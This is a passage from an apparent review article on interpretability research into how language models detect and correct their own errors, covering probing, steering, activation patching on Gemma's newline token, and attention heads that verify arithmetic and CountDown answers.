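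Judging by the reported fractions, the patching tests used only about 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. Averaging the hidden states reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero, which Yuan and colleagues treat as their strongest evidence that the signal isn't causal. But replacing the states entirely did less damage than averaging them, which would be odd if accuracy fell because the original solution's information was lost. Two solutions seldom have the same word at the same position, so their average may be a vector that the model never produces in normal use. Later layers would then fail regardless of the error signal. Averaging the states of two correct solutions would be a useful control, because if accuracy still collapsed, the cause would be the averaging.

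Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.47, or from about five problems solved to seven. A difference of two problems is too small to show whether the intervention worked.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, provide better evidence against steering. They inserted a wrong step into Gemma-2-9B's reasoning and let the model continue. Gemma ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes distinguished these outcomes with 75% accuracy, about eight percentage points better than always guessing the most common one. Accuracy had been 99.9% with labels based on keywords such as "wait", mostly because those labels were flawed. Jia and Mu then steered along a probe direction in 11,556 generations, which had no more effect than steering along random directions.

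Combining eight directions did change the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases in which Gemma had followed the error (25%, 95% interval 15% to 37%), so a single direction may be too simple a target. Explicit corrections were too rare to establish whether steering could prevent them, which would be the most informative result about a sensor.

### Interventions that recovered the right answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) recovers correct answers by changing hidden states. The researchers first had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems step by step. They then asked the same questions but told the models to give only the answer. In this second run, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the hidden state of a single token from the step-by-step solution, taken from the same layer.

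Llama answered only 8.7% of the problems correctly without step-by-step reasoning. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the roughly 200 that Llama had got wrong when it reasoned step by step. So hidden states from failed reasoning can lead to the right answer, and transplanting them doesn't necessarily make the output incoherent.

However, "at least one patch" is an easy criterion to meet. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched every token of the solution at every other layer, which meant nearly 3,000 attempts for a typical problem. They judged success by comparing each result with the known answer, which the model could not do. When they replaced the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still worked. Successful patches were also sparser in failed solutions than in correct ones.

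Many patches seem to have worked by getting Llama to reason again. Llama was instructed not to show any steps, but it often wrote out a full solution after a patch. Of these solutions, 62.5% were correct, compared with 10.8% of the responses that gave only an answer. Patches from early in the original solution were the most successful. This suggests that the patched state often carried an understanding of the problem or a tendency to work through it, and not necessarily a hidden correct answer or a signal that the first attempt had gone wrong.

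In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) repaired errors without using the correct answer. Their prompts paired nouns with action words, added distracting text, and asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. Models often gave a word paired with a different noun, but even then a probe could sometimes read the right word from the hidden state. The probe's output depended on the noun in the question, so it wasn't just detecting which words were in the prompt.

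When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers moved the hidden state towards the probe's choice:

*h′ = h + α‖h‖ · unit(μ_probe − μ_model)*

Here *μ* is the average hidden state for a given word, "unit" scales the difference to length 1, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of the hidden state. When the probe and the model agreed, the program did nothing. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B gained the most, going from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 89%, gained less than one point.

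Steering in the direction chosen by the probe repaired 10–67% of errors, compared with 2–18% for random directions of the same size, so the direction mattered. Steering also made 3–36% of correct answers wrong, because the probe sometimes misread them. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the known correct word repaired only 18% of errors. The chosen layer evidently had little control over that model's answer, so a failure to steer there would be weak evidence about what the probe had read.

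### What could explain the conflict

The successful interventions targeted different information. Yuan and colleagues trained their probe to distinguish wrong solutions from right ones, so its direction encodes at most that a solution is wrong. Removing that information doesn't supply the right answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe identified a specific replacement word, and their intervention pushed the model towards it.

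The later work of Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, shows how much this matters. They sorted the hidden states in each step-by-step solution by whether patching them into a direct-answer run gave the correct answer. From these they built a separate direction for each question:

*d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻*

where *c⁺* is the average of the states that worked and *c⁻* the average of those that didn't. They rotated the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along *d*, without changing its length. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it achieved by reasoning step by step. Rotating towards *c⁻* instead reduced accuracy to 9%.

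Averaging the directions for all the questions in a task removed the benefit, and accuracy stayed at 46%. If useful directions are this specific, a single error direction for all mathematics problems would probably fail. But the result doesn't show that Llama could correct itself in this way, because building each direction required knowing the answer to the question, and a program trained to predict the directions from the prompts alone produced no improvement.

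The way researchers obtain a direction may matter too. Yuan and colleagues steered along the probe's weights, while the two successful steering studies used differences between average hidden states. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so they need not point from one group to the other. Suppose one entry of the hidden state rises with errors but also contains noise, and a second entry contains only that noise. A good classifier gives the second entry a large negative weight to subtract the noise, though that entry is unrelated to errors. Steering along the weights would then change the second entry as well.

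Probing and steering can also work best at different layers. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probes for a model's preferences about time worked best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19–22. A signal may be easiest to read after the layers that could have used it. Task length also matters, because it is much easier to change a one-word answer with a single intervention just before it than to keep a long mathematical solution on track.

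These differences probably explain most of the conflict, although no study has varied them one at a time on the same model and problems. They also limit what the successful repairs show about self-correction. In the word-pairing task, the researchers' program read the hidden state, compared it with the answer and decided whether to intervene. The program therefore served as both detector and evaluator, while the model supplied only the information and the response.

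*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) suggests that models fail mainly at signalling their own errors. The study analysed 15,200 solutions and 27,568 altered continuations from four open-weight models. When the experimenters inserted an expression of uncertainty into the text, the models became more likely to abandon a wrong line of reasoning. But the models didn't reliably produce such expressions when they made errors, and they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. This is consistent with hidden states containing evidence of a mistake that the model often fails to express.

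### Errors and revisions that stay out of the text

Some internal error signals take a form close to words. A July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The lens multiplies a middle-layer state *h* by a matrix *J* and then by the output matrix *W*, giving the readout *WJh* (leaving out a rescaling step). The matrix *J* estimates how a small change in *h* affects the final layer at the current and later positions, averaged over many texts. The readout lists the words that *h* makes the model more likely to use, now or later.

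In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens picked up recognition of a bug in code that the model was reading. In another test, a model was told to suppress a thought and failed, and the word "damn" appeared in the readout. These readouts are better candidates for a usable error signal than a probe's output, because the lens is built from the average effect of internal activity on what the model writes. They are still individual examples, and they don't show that the signal led to a correction.

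A model can also change its answer before writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its hidden state repeatedly through the same four layers. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so the researchers could decode the answer it would give after each one. They tested it on 260 multiple-choice questions, with 30 passes per question.

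When Huginn was asked how starfish are classified, its leading answer was first "fish" and later "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three consecutive passes, and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases. It moved to the correct answer in 52% of the backtracking cases. In 72% of them, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as with "fish".

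Here the model revises a provisional answer that it hasn't yet written, without using a restart phrase. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in those without, but the two groups contained different questions, so backtracking may not have caused the difference.

A switch does not require an error detector either. The association between "starfish" and "fish" might take effect in fewer passes than the knowledge that starfish are echinoderms. The correct answer would then replace the wrong one without any component detecting a mistake. Cui and Ye made the wrong options less plausible and found that Huginn settled on an answer sooner, but they did not intervene on the backtracking itself. To distinguish a detector from slow accumulation, researchers could look for activity that predicts a switch, remove it, and check whether Huginn keeps answering "fish" while still answering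 easy questions normally.

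## Patching the token after an answer to find the evaluator

In the word-pairing experiment, the researchers' program decided when the model was wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* looks for a point where a model makes that judgment itself. The experimenters asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its own answers to trivia questions. They could predict its verdict from the hidden state one token after the answer, before the prompt asked for a verdict. When they restored that state in a damaged run, Gemma regained most of its ability to reject wrong answers. This is the strongest evidence for a separate evaluator, but the experimenters did not trace the signal as far as a corrected answer in any of their tests.

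### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out the two accounts of confidence mathematically. They model a person who has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. The person receives noisy evidence, *x*, and answers "right" if it is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same number. If the two directions are equally likely, and the evidence is centred on +1 or −1 with a variance of 1, then

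*P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))*

When the evidence *x* is 0.05, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.52. Weaker evidence lowers the confidence towards 0.5, but once *x* falls below zero, the person answers "left" instead. Confidence in the chosen answer therefore never drops below 0.5, so the person can never conclude that the other answer was more likely.

In a second-order model, the person judges the choice with a second piece of evidence, *u*, which is only partly correlated with *x*. Suppose *x* was slightly negative, so the person answered "left", but *u* is 1.5. If *u* has the same variance as *x* and a correlation of 0.5 with it, confidence in "left" falls to about 0.2, and the person can recognise the mistake. At a correlation of 1, *u* adds no information beyond *x*, so the person can no longer recognise mistakes this way.

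In a language model, the token probabilities play the part of *x*. Gemma used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so at every step these probabilities favoured the token it wrote. They might favour it only weakly, but they could not favour a different one. (A different sequence of several tokens could still have a higher total probability, but answers here were typically one to three tokens long.)

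However, the limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two options, and a trivia question has many possible answers. If the most probable answer has a probability of 0.2, a model can reasonably call it wrong without knowing a better one. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of signal can be very useful in simple visual tasks. Models that were free to abstain withheld answers with small logit differences, and nearly all the answers they gave were correct. So a model could reject some of its wrong trivia answers with a first-order signal alone. To show that Gemma uses a second-order signal, we need evidence that its verdicts depend on something the token probabilities don't contain.

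### Judging and revising trivia answers

The experiment used three prompts for each of 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. In the first, Gemma gave a short answer without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second, it saw the question and its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, Y or N. In the third, it also saw this verdict and gave what it believed to be the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the final ones.

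Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. If "N" counts as the alarm, the hit rate is 32% and the false-alarm rate 2%, so

*d′ = z(0.32) − z(0.02) = −0.47 + 2.05 ≈ 1.59*

The paper reports 1.67. Rounding can explain most of the difference, because *z* changes steeply for rates near zero, and a false-alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 2% would add 0.12. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of detected errors as 30.8%, which with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% produces 1.67. The criterion *c* is 1.34 on this scale (the paper counts "Y" as the response of interest, which reverses the sign). Gemma could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was very reluctant to reject an answer.

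Gemma rejected other wrong answers more readily than its own. On 1,929 of the questions, the experimenters also showed it wrong answers written by GPT-4o, presented as "the candidate's answer". Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, but 31% of GPT-4o's plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its own mistakes are presumably the wrong answers that best fit what it has learned. Since Gemma can also judge answers it didn't write, the evaluation doesn't seem to need a record of how an answer was produced.

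Among Gemma's wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones it caught with an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while its stated confidence scored 0.74. This is good evidence against a purely first-order account, but it doesn't establish a second-order one. Fleming and Daw also describe a model in which a person keeps adding evidence to *x* after choosing, which allows error detection too. In that model, though, confidence should still reflect all the evidence behind the original choice, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.48.

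The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence. The paper argues that a better second answer must come from the evaluative process, because greedy decoding involves no randomness. But the third prompt differs from the first, and changing the prompt can change the greedy answer. The first prompt also forbade reasoning, while the second answers often included it. Running the third prompt without the verdict would show how much of the gain comes from these differences alone.

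Gemma also revised some answers it had endorsed. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. It had endorsed so many wrong answers that they made up 328 of the 856 it changed. In both groups, about a third of the new answers were right.

### Why the newline is a useful place to look

In the second prompt, a newline separates Gemma's answer from the instruction to verify it. A transformer's causal attention mask lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at the newline can combine information from the question and the whole answer, but not from the instruction. Any verdict encoded there must have formed before the model processed the instruction.

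The last token of the answer can also draw on the whole answer. But its hidden state represents part of the answer, so an experimenter who disrupts it can't tell whether the model has lost the evaluation or the answer being evaluated. Disrupting the newline's state separates the two better, although that state could also contain a copy of the answer.

Earlier work had pointed to this token. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether Gemma works out its confidence only on request or stores it beforehand. They took the newline state from an answer that Gemma had rated with low confidence and inserted it while Gemma was rating a different answer that it would normally have rated highly. Its stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. These changes were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, which measured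 how much disruption to expect from any swap. Interventions at the token just before the answer, whose state produces the answer's first token, had no effect on confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues then traced the route from the answer to the rating by blocking attention between positions, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22–28. Blocking the final colon, where Gemma writes the rating, from attending to the newline changed about 21%, mostly around layers 30–36. Blocking the colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed only about 10%, the same as in a control condition. These results support a route from the answer through the newline to the rating, but each block left most ratings unchanged, so it is probably not the only route.

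### Predicting the verdict and the revision

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested whether the same newline predicts error detection. A linear probe on its hidden state after layer 30, about halfway through the network, predicted Gemma's Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986. A classifier that used the token probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct reached 0.908. The gap was larger among wrong answers, where the probe reached 0.958 and the classifier 0.715.

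As with the probes for mathematical errors, the signal might reflect only how hard the question is. To check, the experimenters sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as a measure of Gemma's knowledge. A classifier given this measure, the stated confidence, the token probabilities and the verdict scored 0.919 at predicting whether Gemma would change its answer. Adding the newline probe raised the score to 0.958. The experimenters also report that the directions for knowledge and for the verdict are almost at right angles, but this is weaker evidence because two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions usually are too.

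The paper's most ambitious claim is that the newline state encodes whether Gemma can fix a mistake. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the combined behavioural measures. Since 0.475 is effectively chance, the probe's real gain is about 0.11 over the chance level of 0.5. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.65 for the probe's AUROC, given that about a third of the revisions succeeded. A classifier that used only word frequencies and text lengths scored 0.585 when predicting whether the second answer was correct, although perhaps not on the same 856 cases. The newline state may carry some signal, but it is too weak to guide revision.

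The probe scored higher in other tests, reaching 0.68 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.81–0.86 when Gemma was correcting the substitute answers. Gemma had usually answered those questions correctly itself, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting whether Gemma knew the answer. On a task with three possible labels, the probe reached 0.86, but it may partly have been picking up which wrong label Gemma had chosen. A probe trained on one task was close to chance on the other (0.55 and 0.48), so these results don't point to a general signal that the model can fix an error.

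### Corrupting the answer and restoring the newline

In causal tests on 1,000 trivia trials, the experimenters replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer, with averages from other trials. This left the question intact but removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging, and *d′* fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer. Restoring it at the newline in layer 30 raised *d′* to 0.89, recovering 74% of the drop.

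A separate test left the answer intact and replaced the state at one position with an average over trials balanced between right and wrong answers and between Y and N verdicts. Without replacement, *d′* in this test was 1.20.

| Position | Best *d′* when restored | *d′* when replaced by an average |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (layer 15) | −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Newline | 0.89 (layer 30) | About 1.2 at every layer |
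| Token after the newline | No recovery | About 1.2 at every layer |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | 0.0 (layers 40–60) |

Judging by the layers involved, information seems to pass from the answer to the newline and then to the end of the prompt, where Gemma writes its verdict. The newline state is sufficient for most of the detection but not necessary, because the last answer token carries much of the same signal. At layer 27, averaging out the last answer token alone left a *d′* of 0.82, and averaging out the newline as well reduced it to 0.31. By layer 30, averaging out the newline as well caused no additional loss, even though restoring the newline worked best at that layer. Other positions must by then have held enough information for the verdict.

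Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, but corrupting the answer reduced *d′* only from 1.44 to 0.83, which left less detection to restore.

The model apparently did not use the verdict at the token after the newline. Probes predicted the verdict from that token and from several later positions, but restoring that token, or the position nine tokens after the newline, had no effect at any layer. But these tests changed one position at a time, and several positions might pass on the signal together. Kumaran and colleagues found a hint of this in their confidence experiments. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the newline to the rating had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or so tokens in between relayed the information.

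The evidence that the newline carries a verdict is also incomplete. The restored state came from the same question and answer, so it might have carried the answer's identity, and later layers might then have evaluated the answer. Swapping newline states between rejected and endorsed answers would test this. Kumaran and colleagues made such swaps for stated confidence, but *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* did not make them for the Y or N verdict.

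### A verdict can be wrong

If the newline stores an evaluation of the answer, that evaluation may not closely track correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the state just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Some gap is expected because the decision depends on the model's own internal states, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Still, the signal looks more like readiness to stand by an answer than knowledge that the answer is right.

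Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four other models on cases where a model's verdict on an answer is wrong, such as when it endorses 197 as the product of 14 and 14. Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the models' verdicts. Lu then applied the direction from mathematics to questions about films, and the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. A probe trained to detect errors may therefore be reading an evaluator's verdict instead of a sensor's response to the error. The result may not hold for ordinary errors, because Lu selected questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident verdicts.

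### The missing heads and the path to a new answer

The tests on Gemma changed whole residual-stream vectors, so they locate a signal at a position and a layer but don't identify the attention heads and MLP layers that write it. For arithmetic, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced error detection to attention heads called "consistency heads".

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) identified individual components that affect stated confidence in two models with about 3 billion parameters. They replaced wrong answers that the models had rated highly with the correct ones, and selected cases where this made the models less confident. They then replaced each component's activity in the original run with its activity in the altered run. The preference for high ratings fell most when they did this for an MLP layer in Qwen (layer 30) and an attention head in Llama (layer 14).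 But they intervened at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating. These components may therefore belong to the output stage for confidence reports, and other components could write the signal at Gemma's newline.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* also doesn't show how the verdict leads to the revised answer. Its causal tests all measured the Y or N, not the second answer. The paper suggests that reasoning models may use the same signal to trigger backtracking, but reports no tests of one. Even in Gemma, the newline state may have no direct influence on the revision, because the third prompt includes the written verdict and Gemma could be responding to the letter N. Researchers could separate these two effects by changing the letter while keeping the newline state fixed, then swapping the newline state while keeping the letter fixed, and counting how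 often Gemma changes its answer in each case.

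## Tracing the attention heads that check an answer

The experiments on Gemma located a verdict at a newline but didn't identify the components that compute it. Two 2025 studies of arithmetic identified individual attention heads that help check an answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found them in four small models that judged worked sums. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found them in a model trained to solve a number puzzle and label each of its own attempts. In both cases, the heads seem to compare two numbers that are already in the text. If the numbers match, the model usually accepts the answer, even when the arithmetic behind it is wrong.

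### Comparing the digits in a worked sum

Bertolazzi and colleagues built short problems from eight templates. In a typical one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution gives 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", which the model completes with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". To plant an error, they changed the result of the sum, the final answer or both to another number from 10 to 19.

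They used attribution patching to estimate which connections between components affected the choice of word. For each template, a circuit of 100–900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, reproduced the full model's logit difference almost exactly. Most of these connections were in the middle layers at the position of the final answer, where the model first has both numbers to compare. The circuits for the two kinds of error overlapped. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one had 245 connections and the other had 53, with 49 in both.

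Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for these circuits using only prompts that the models judged correctly, and circuits found this way may not explain a model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the 26-head circuit for GPT-2's name task. The circuit's output matched the full model's on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The explanation for the arithmetic models' failures therefore depends on further tests of individual heads.

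Qwen splits 16 into two tokens, "1" and "6". Head 2 in layer 12 attended strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum's result when the two digits matched, and weakly when they differed. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads like this "consistency heads". They found several in each model, along with others that attended most strongly when the numbers differed.

| Sum as written | Final answer | Attention between first digits | Attention between second digits | Correct verdict |
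|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 13 | High | High | Valid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 | High | Low | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 | High | Low | Invalid |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 | High | High | Invalid |

In the last row, the 6 in the answer matches the 6 in the sum, so the head's attention looks the same as for the correct solution. A model that relies on this comparison should accept the answer, and the models usually did. The next table shows how often each model correctly judged both members of a pair, one with an error and one without, so a model that always answered "valid" would score zero.

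| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Qwen-2.5-Math was the best at catching errors when the numbers differed and the worst when they matched but were wrong, as one would expect if it did little more than compare them.

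### Changing where the heads attend

To test whether the consistency heads affect the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran the models on solutions with the same wrong number in both places. They replaced the heads' attention with the attention recorded when only the sum was wrong. They did this for six heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, two in Qwen-2.5-Math, six in Llama and five in Phi. All four models became much better at rejecting the solutions, even though the numbers in the text still matched.

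However, the experimenters also multiplied the copied attention by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights normally sum to 1, so this put the heads in a state the models never produce on their own. The verdict could have changed because of the copied pattern, the amplification or both. Copying the attention without amplifying it, and amplifying the original attention without replacing it, would separate these explanations.

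In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the consistency heads are all in layers 12 and 13, but the six randomly chosen control heads were in layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27. Control heads from the same layers would have been a better comparison. The procedure also patched only the flawed solution in each pair, so a patch that made the model answer "invalid" to every solution would have scored well.

At best, this test shows that the heads' attention is enough to change the verdict. It does not show whether the consistency heads are necessary, because Bertolazzi and colleagues did not disable them and check whether the models still caught ordinary mismatches.

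### Checking before the sum is ready

All four models could do these sums and always gave the right result when a prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =". Bertolazzi and colleagues think the models failed to use this ability because they check the answer in earlier layers than the ones where they finish the calculation. The researchers call this the "validation gap".

A head in layer 12 can read only what earlier layers have written, even at previous tokens, because it reads those tokens' states at the same depth. If the model doesn't compute 13 until a later layer, the head can't compare it with the 16 in the text.

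The circuits for calculating the sums were mostly in higher layers, and linear probes recovered the correct result from Qwen-2.5-1.5B only in its higher layers. But a probe can miss information that is present, as Sun and colleagues found when they tried to read digits with a linear probe. The pattern across models is also mixed. Probes found some information about the correct result in Phi's middle layers, and Phi caught the most matching errors. Qwen-2.5-Math caught the fewest, even though probes were moderately accurate in its middle layers too.

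The strongest evidence comes from moving the result to an earlier layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the experimenters took the layer-22 state at the first digit of the written result and added it to the layer-1 state at the second digit, where the text had a 6. The model uses the layer-22 state to predict the next digit, so it should encode the 3 in 13. Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on errors in the sum alone fell little. Only two other models, Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi, had large gains, while Llama improved modestly.

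The gain doesn't show that the consistency heads made the new comparison, because other heads could also have used the added state. In the published abstract, Bertolazzi and colleagues offer the validation gap as an explanation for smaller models only.

### A model that labels its own attempts

In the arithmetic task, the experimenters wrote the solutions and asked for a verdict. Lee and colleagues instead studied the verdicts a model gives while solving a problem. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They rewarded correct answers and the required format. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries combinations until it finds 40 × 14 / 20.

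Training made the model's output very uniform. Each attempt ends with "(this works)" or a label such as "(not 28)", so the word after the opening bracket gives the verdict. This let the researchers compare the model's internal activity at the same point in hundreds of solutions.

To check an attempt, the model only has to compare the number it has written with the target. In the paper's example, the target is 28, and the model writes 40 − 14 − 20 = 10 − 20 = −10 and labels the attempt "not 28". The label is right, since the correct result is 6, but the model does not flag the arithmetic error.

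Lee and colleagues first worked backwards from the output. Just before the verdict, the logit lens showed words such as "SUCCESS" and "yes" in the late layers for correct solutions, and Chinese words meaning "does not conform" for incorrect ones. Linear probes could distinguish solved from unsolved attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers. The researchers then looked for MLP weights that pointed in similar directions to the probes. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

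*MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …*

Here *m* is a neuron's activity and *v* is the vector it adds to the residual stream. In each layer, Lee and colleagues selected the 50 vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction. Many of the vectors in the later layers promoted words such as "success" or "incorrect".

Lee and colleagues also worked forwards from the prompt. Since the target is in the prompt, a head that checks an attempt should attend to it. When the model had just reached the right number, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target. They call these "previous-token heads" because the heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. These heads resemble the Duplicate Token Heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. All but one of the 33 were in layer 22 or below, while the selected vectors with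 interpretable words were mostly in the second half of the network.

To connect the two sets, Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly each head's output would activate the "success" neurons:

*score = average of φ(gᵢM) · (uᵢM)*

The matrix *M* describes how a head transforms the information it copies. The weights *gᵢ* and *uᵢ* determine what activates neuron *i*, and *φ* is the MLP layer's nonlinear function. The calculation uses only the model's weights and ignores the layers in between, so it can suggest a connection but not prove one. Lee and colleagues ranked the heads by this score and removed them one at a time. Verification failed after they had removed only three heads, all in layer 17.

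### Removing the three heads

The main test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and labelled correctly. Each time the model was due to give a verdict, the program set the chosen heads' output to zero. Zeroing either all 33 heads or just the three made the model reject nearly all of its correct solutions and keep searching. Random sets of heads of the same size, drawn from the whole model, served as a baseline.

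Because all 300 puzzles had correct solutions, a model that always wrote "not" would count as a perfect result. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs these heads to recognise a correct answer, but not that it needs them to reject a wrong one. The heads seem to signal a match, and without that signal the model defaults to "not". Removing heads that signalled errors should instead make the model accept wrong answers.

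Setting the heads' output to zero may also exaggerate their importance, as Li and Janson found in GPT-2. The model continued to write attempts in the usual format, so the ablation did not destroy its general abilities. But a zero output might affect later layers in the same way as a "no match" signal. Mean ablation over a balanced set of correct and incorrect attempts would reduce this problem.

Removing the three heads reduced the activity of most "success" neurons to around zero or below, which supports the proposed connection. But these neurons can't account for all of the heads' effect. When Lee and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero and left the heads alone, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (depending on which of the paper's figures one uses), but "this" remained the most likely word.

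The "incorrect" vectors explain part of the difference. Inactive neurons in this model often have slightly negative activity, and subtracting a little of an "incorrect" vector pushes the output towards "correct". Removing both sets of vectors therefore disrupted verification more than removing the "success" set alone. Researchers could measure how much of the heads' effect passes through these neurons by removing the heads while holding the neurons at their original values.

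The count of three heads also depends on the method. With other settings and ranking methods, Lee and colleagues usually needed 8 to 17 heads to disable verification. Head 14 of layer 17 appears in every set they list, but one set lacks head 10 and another lacks head 11. They conclude that they have found critical components but not a complete circuit.

### The base model and DeepSeek-R1

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-3B before its CountDown training, using five worked examples in the prompt to teach it the format. Removing the 33 heads again disrupted nearly all verdicts, counting cases where the model first rejected a correct solution but later accepted it. Removing the three heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

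However, the three heads came from a search of the trained model, so one would expect them to work best there. A new search of the base model might find a different small set. Reinforcement learning also does not necessarily improve checking. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu et al. (2025) found that it made tiny transformers reflect more often on tasks such as Sudoku without reliably reducing their verification errors.

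The mechanism was much less concentrated in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Lee and colleagues transferred their probe direction to it using a linear map between the two models' word vectors. They found similar "success" and "incorrect" vectors, but had to remove 351 of the model's 1,920 heads to disrupt nearly all verdicts, even when they counted temporary failures as disruptions. Removing a larger group of 552 heads was less effective.

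Most of the failures caused by the ablation were temporary. The model would label a correct solution "not 62", then correct itself by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this recovery as a sign of a larger verification circuit.

The timing of the ablation might also explain the recovery. In the main experiment, the program disabled the heads only when a verdict was due. If it did the same here, the heads would have been working again when the model wrote "Wait", so the recovery would not require additional checking heads. Keeping the heads disabled for the rest of the response would test this.

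The model may also have recovered by working through the comparison in words. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), disabling three heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual reasoning task to chance, but the model still scored 100% when it wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning can thus bypass heads that a direct answer depends on. In the arithmetic models, it could also help close the validation gap, because a result the model writes down becomes available to the earliest layers at the next token.

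### Sensor, evaluator or both

The consistency heads respond to a mismatch between two numbers, so they meet the definition of a sensor for that kind of error. But they don't check the arithmetic itself, so if the final answer was also 16, they would treat 5 + 8 = 16 and 8 + 8 = 16 as equally consistent.

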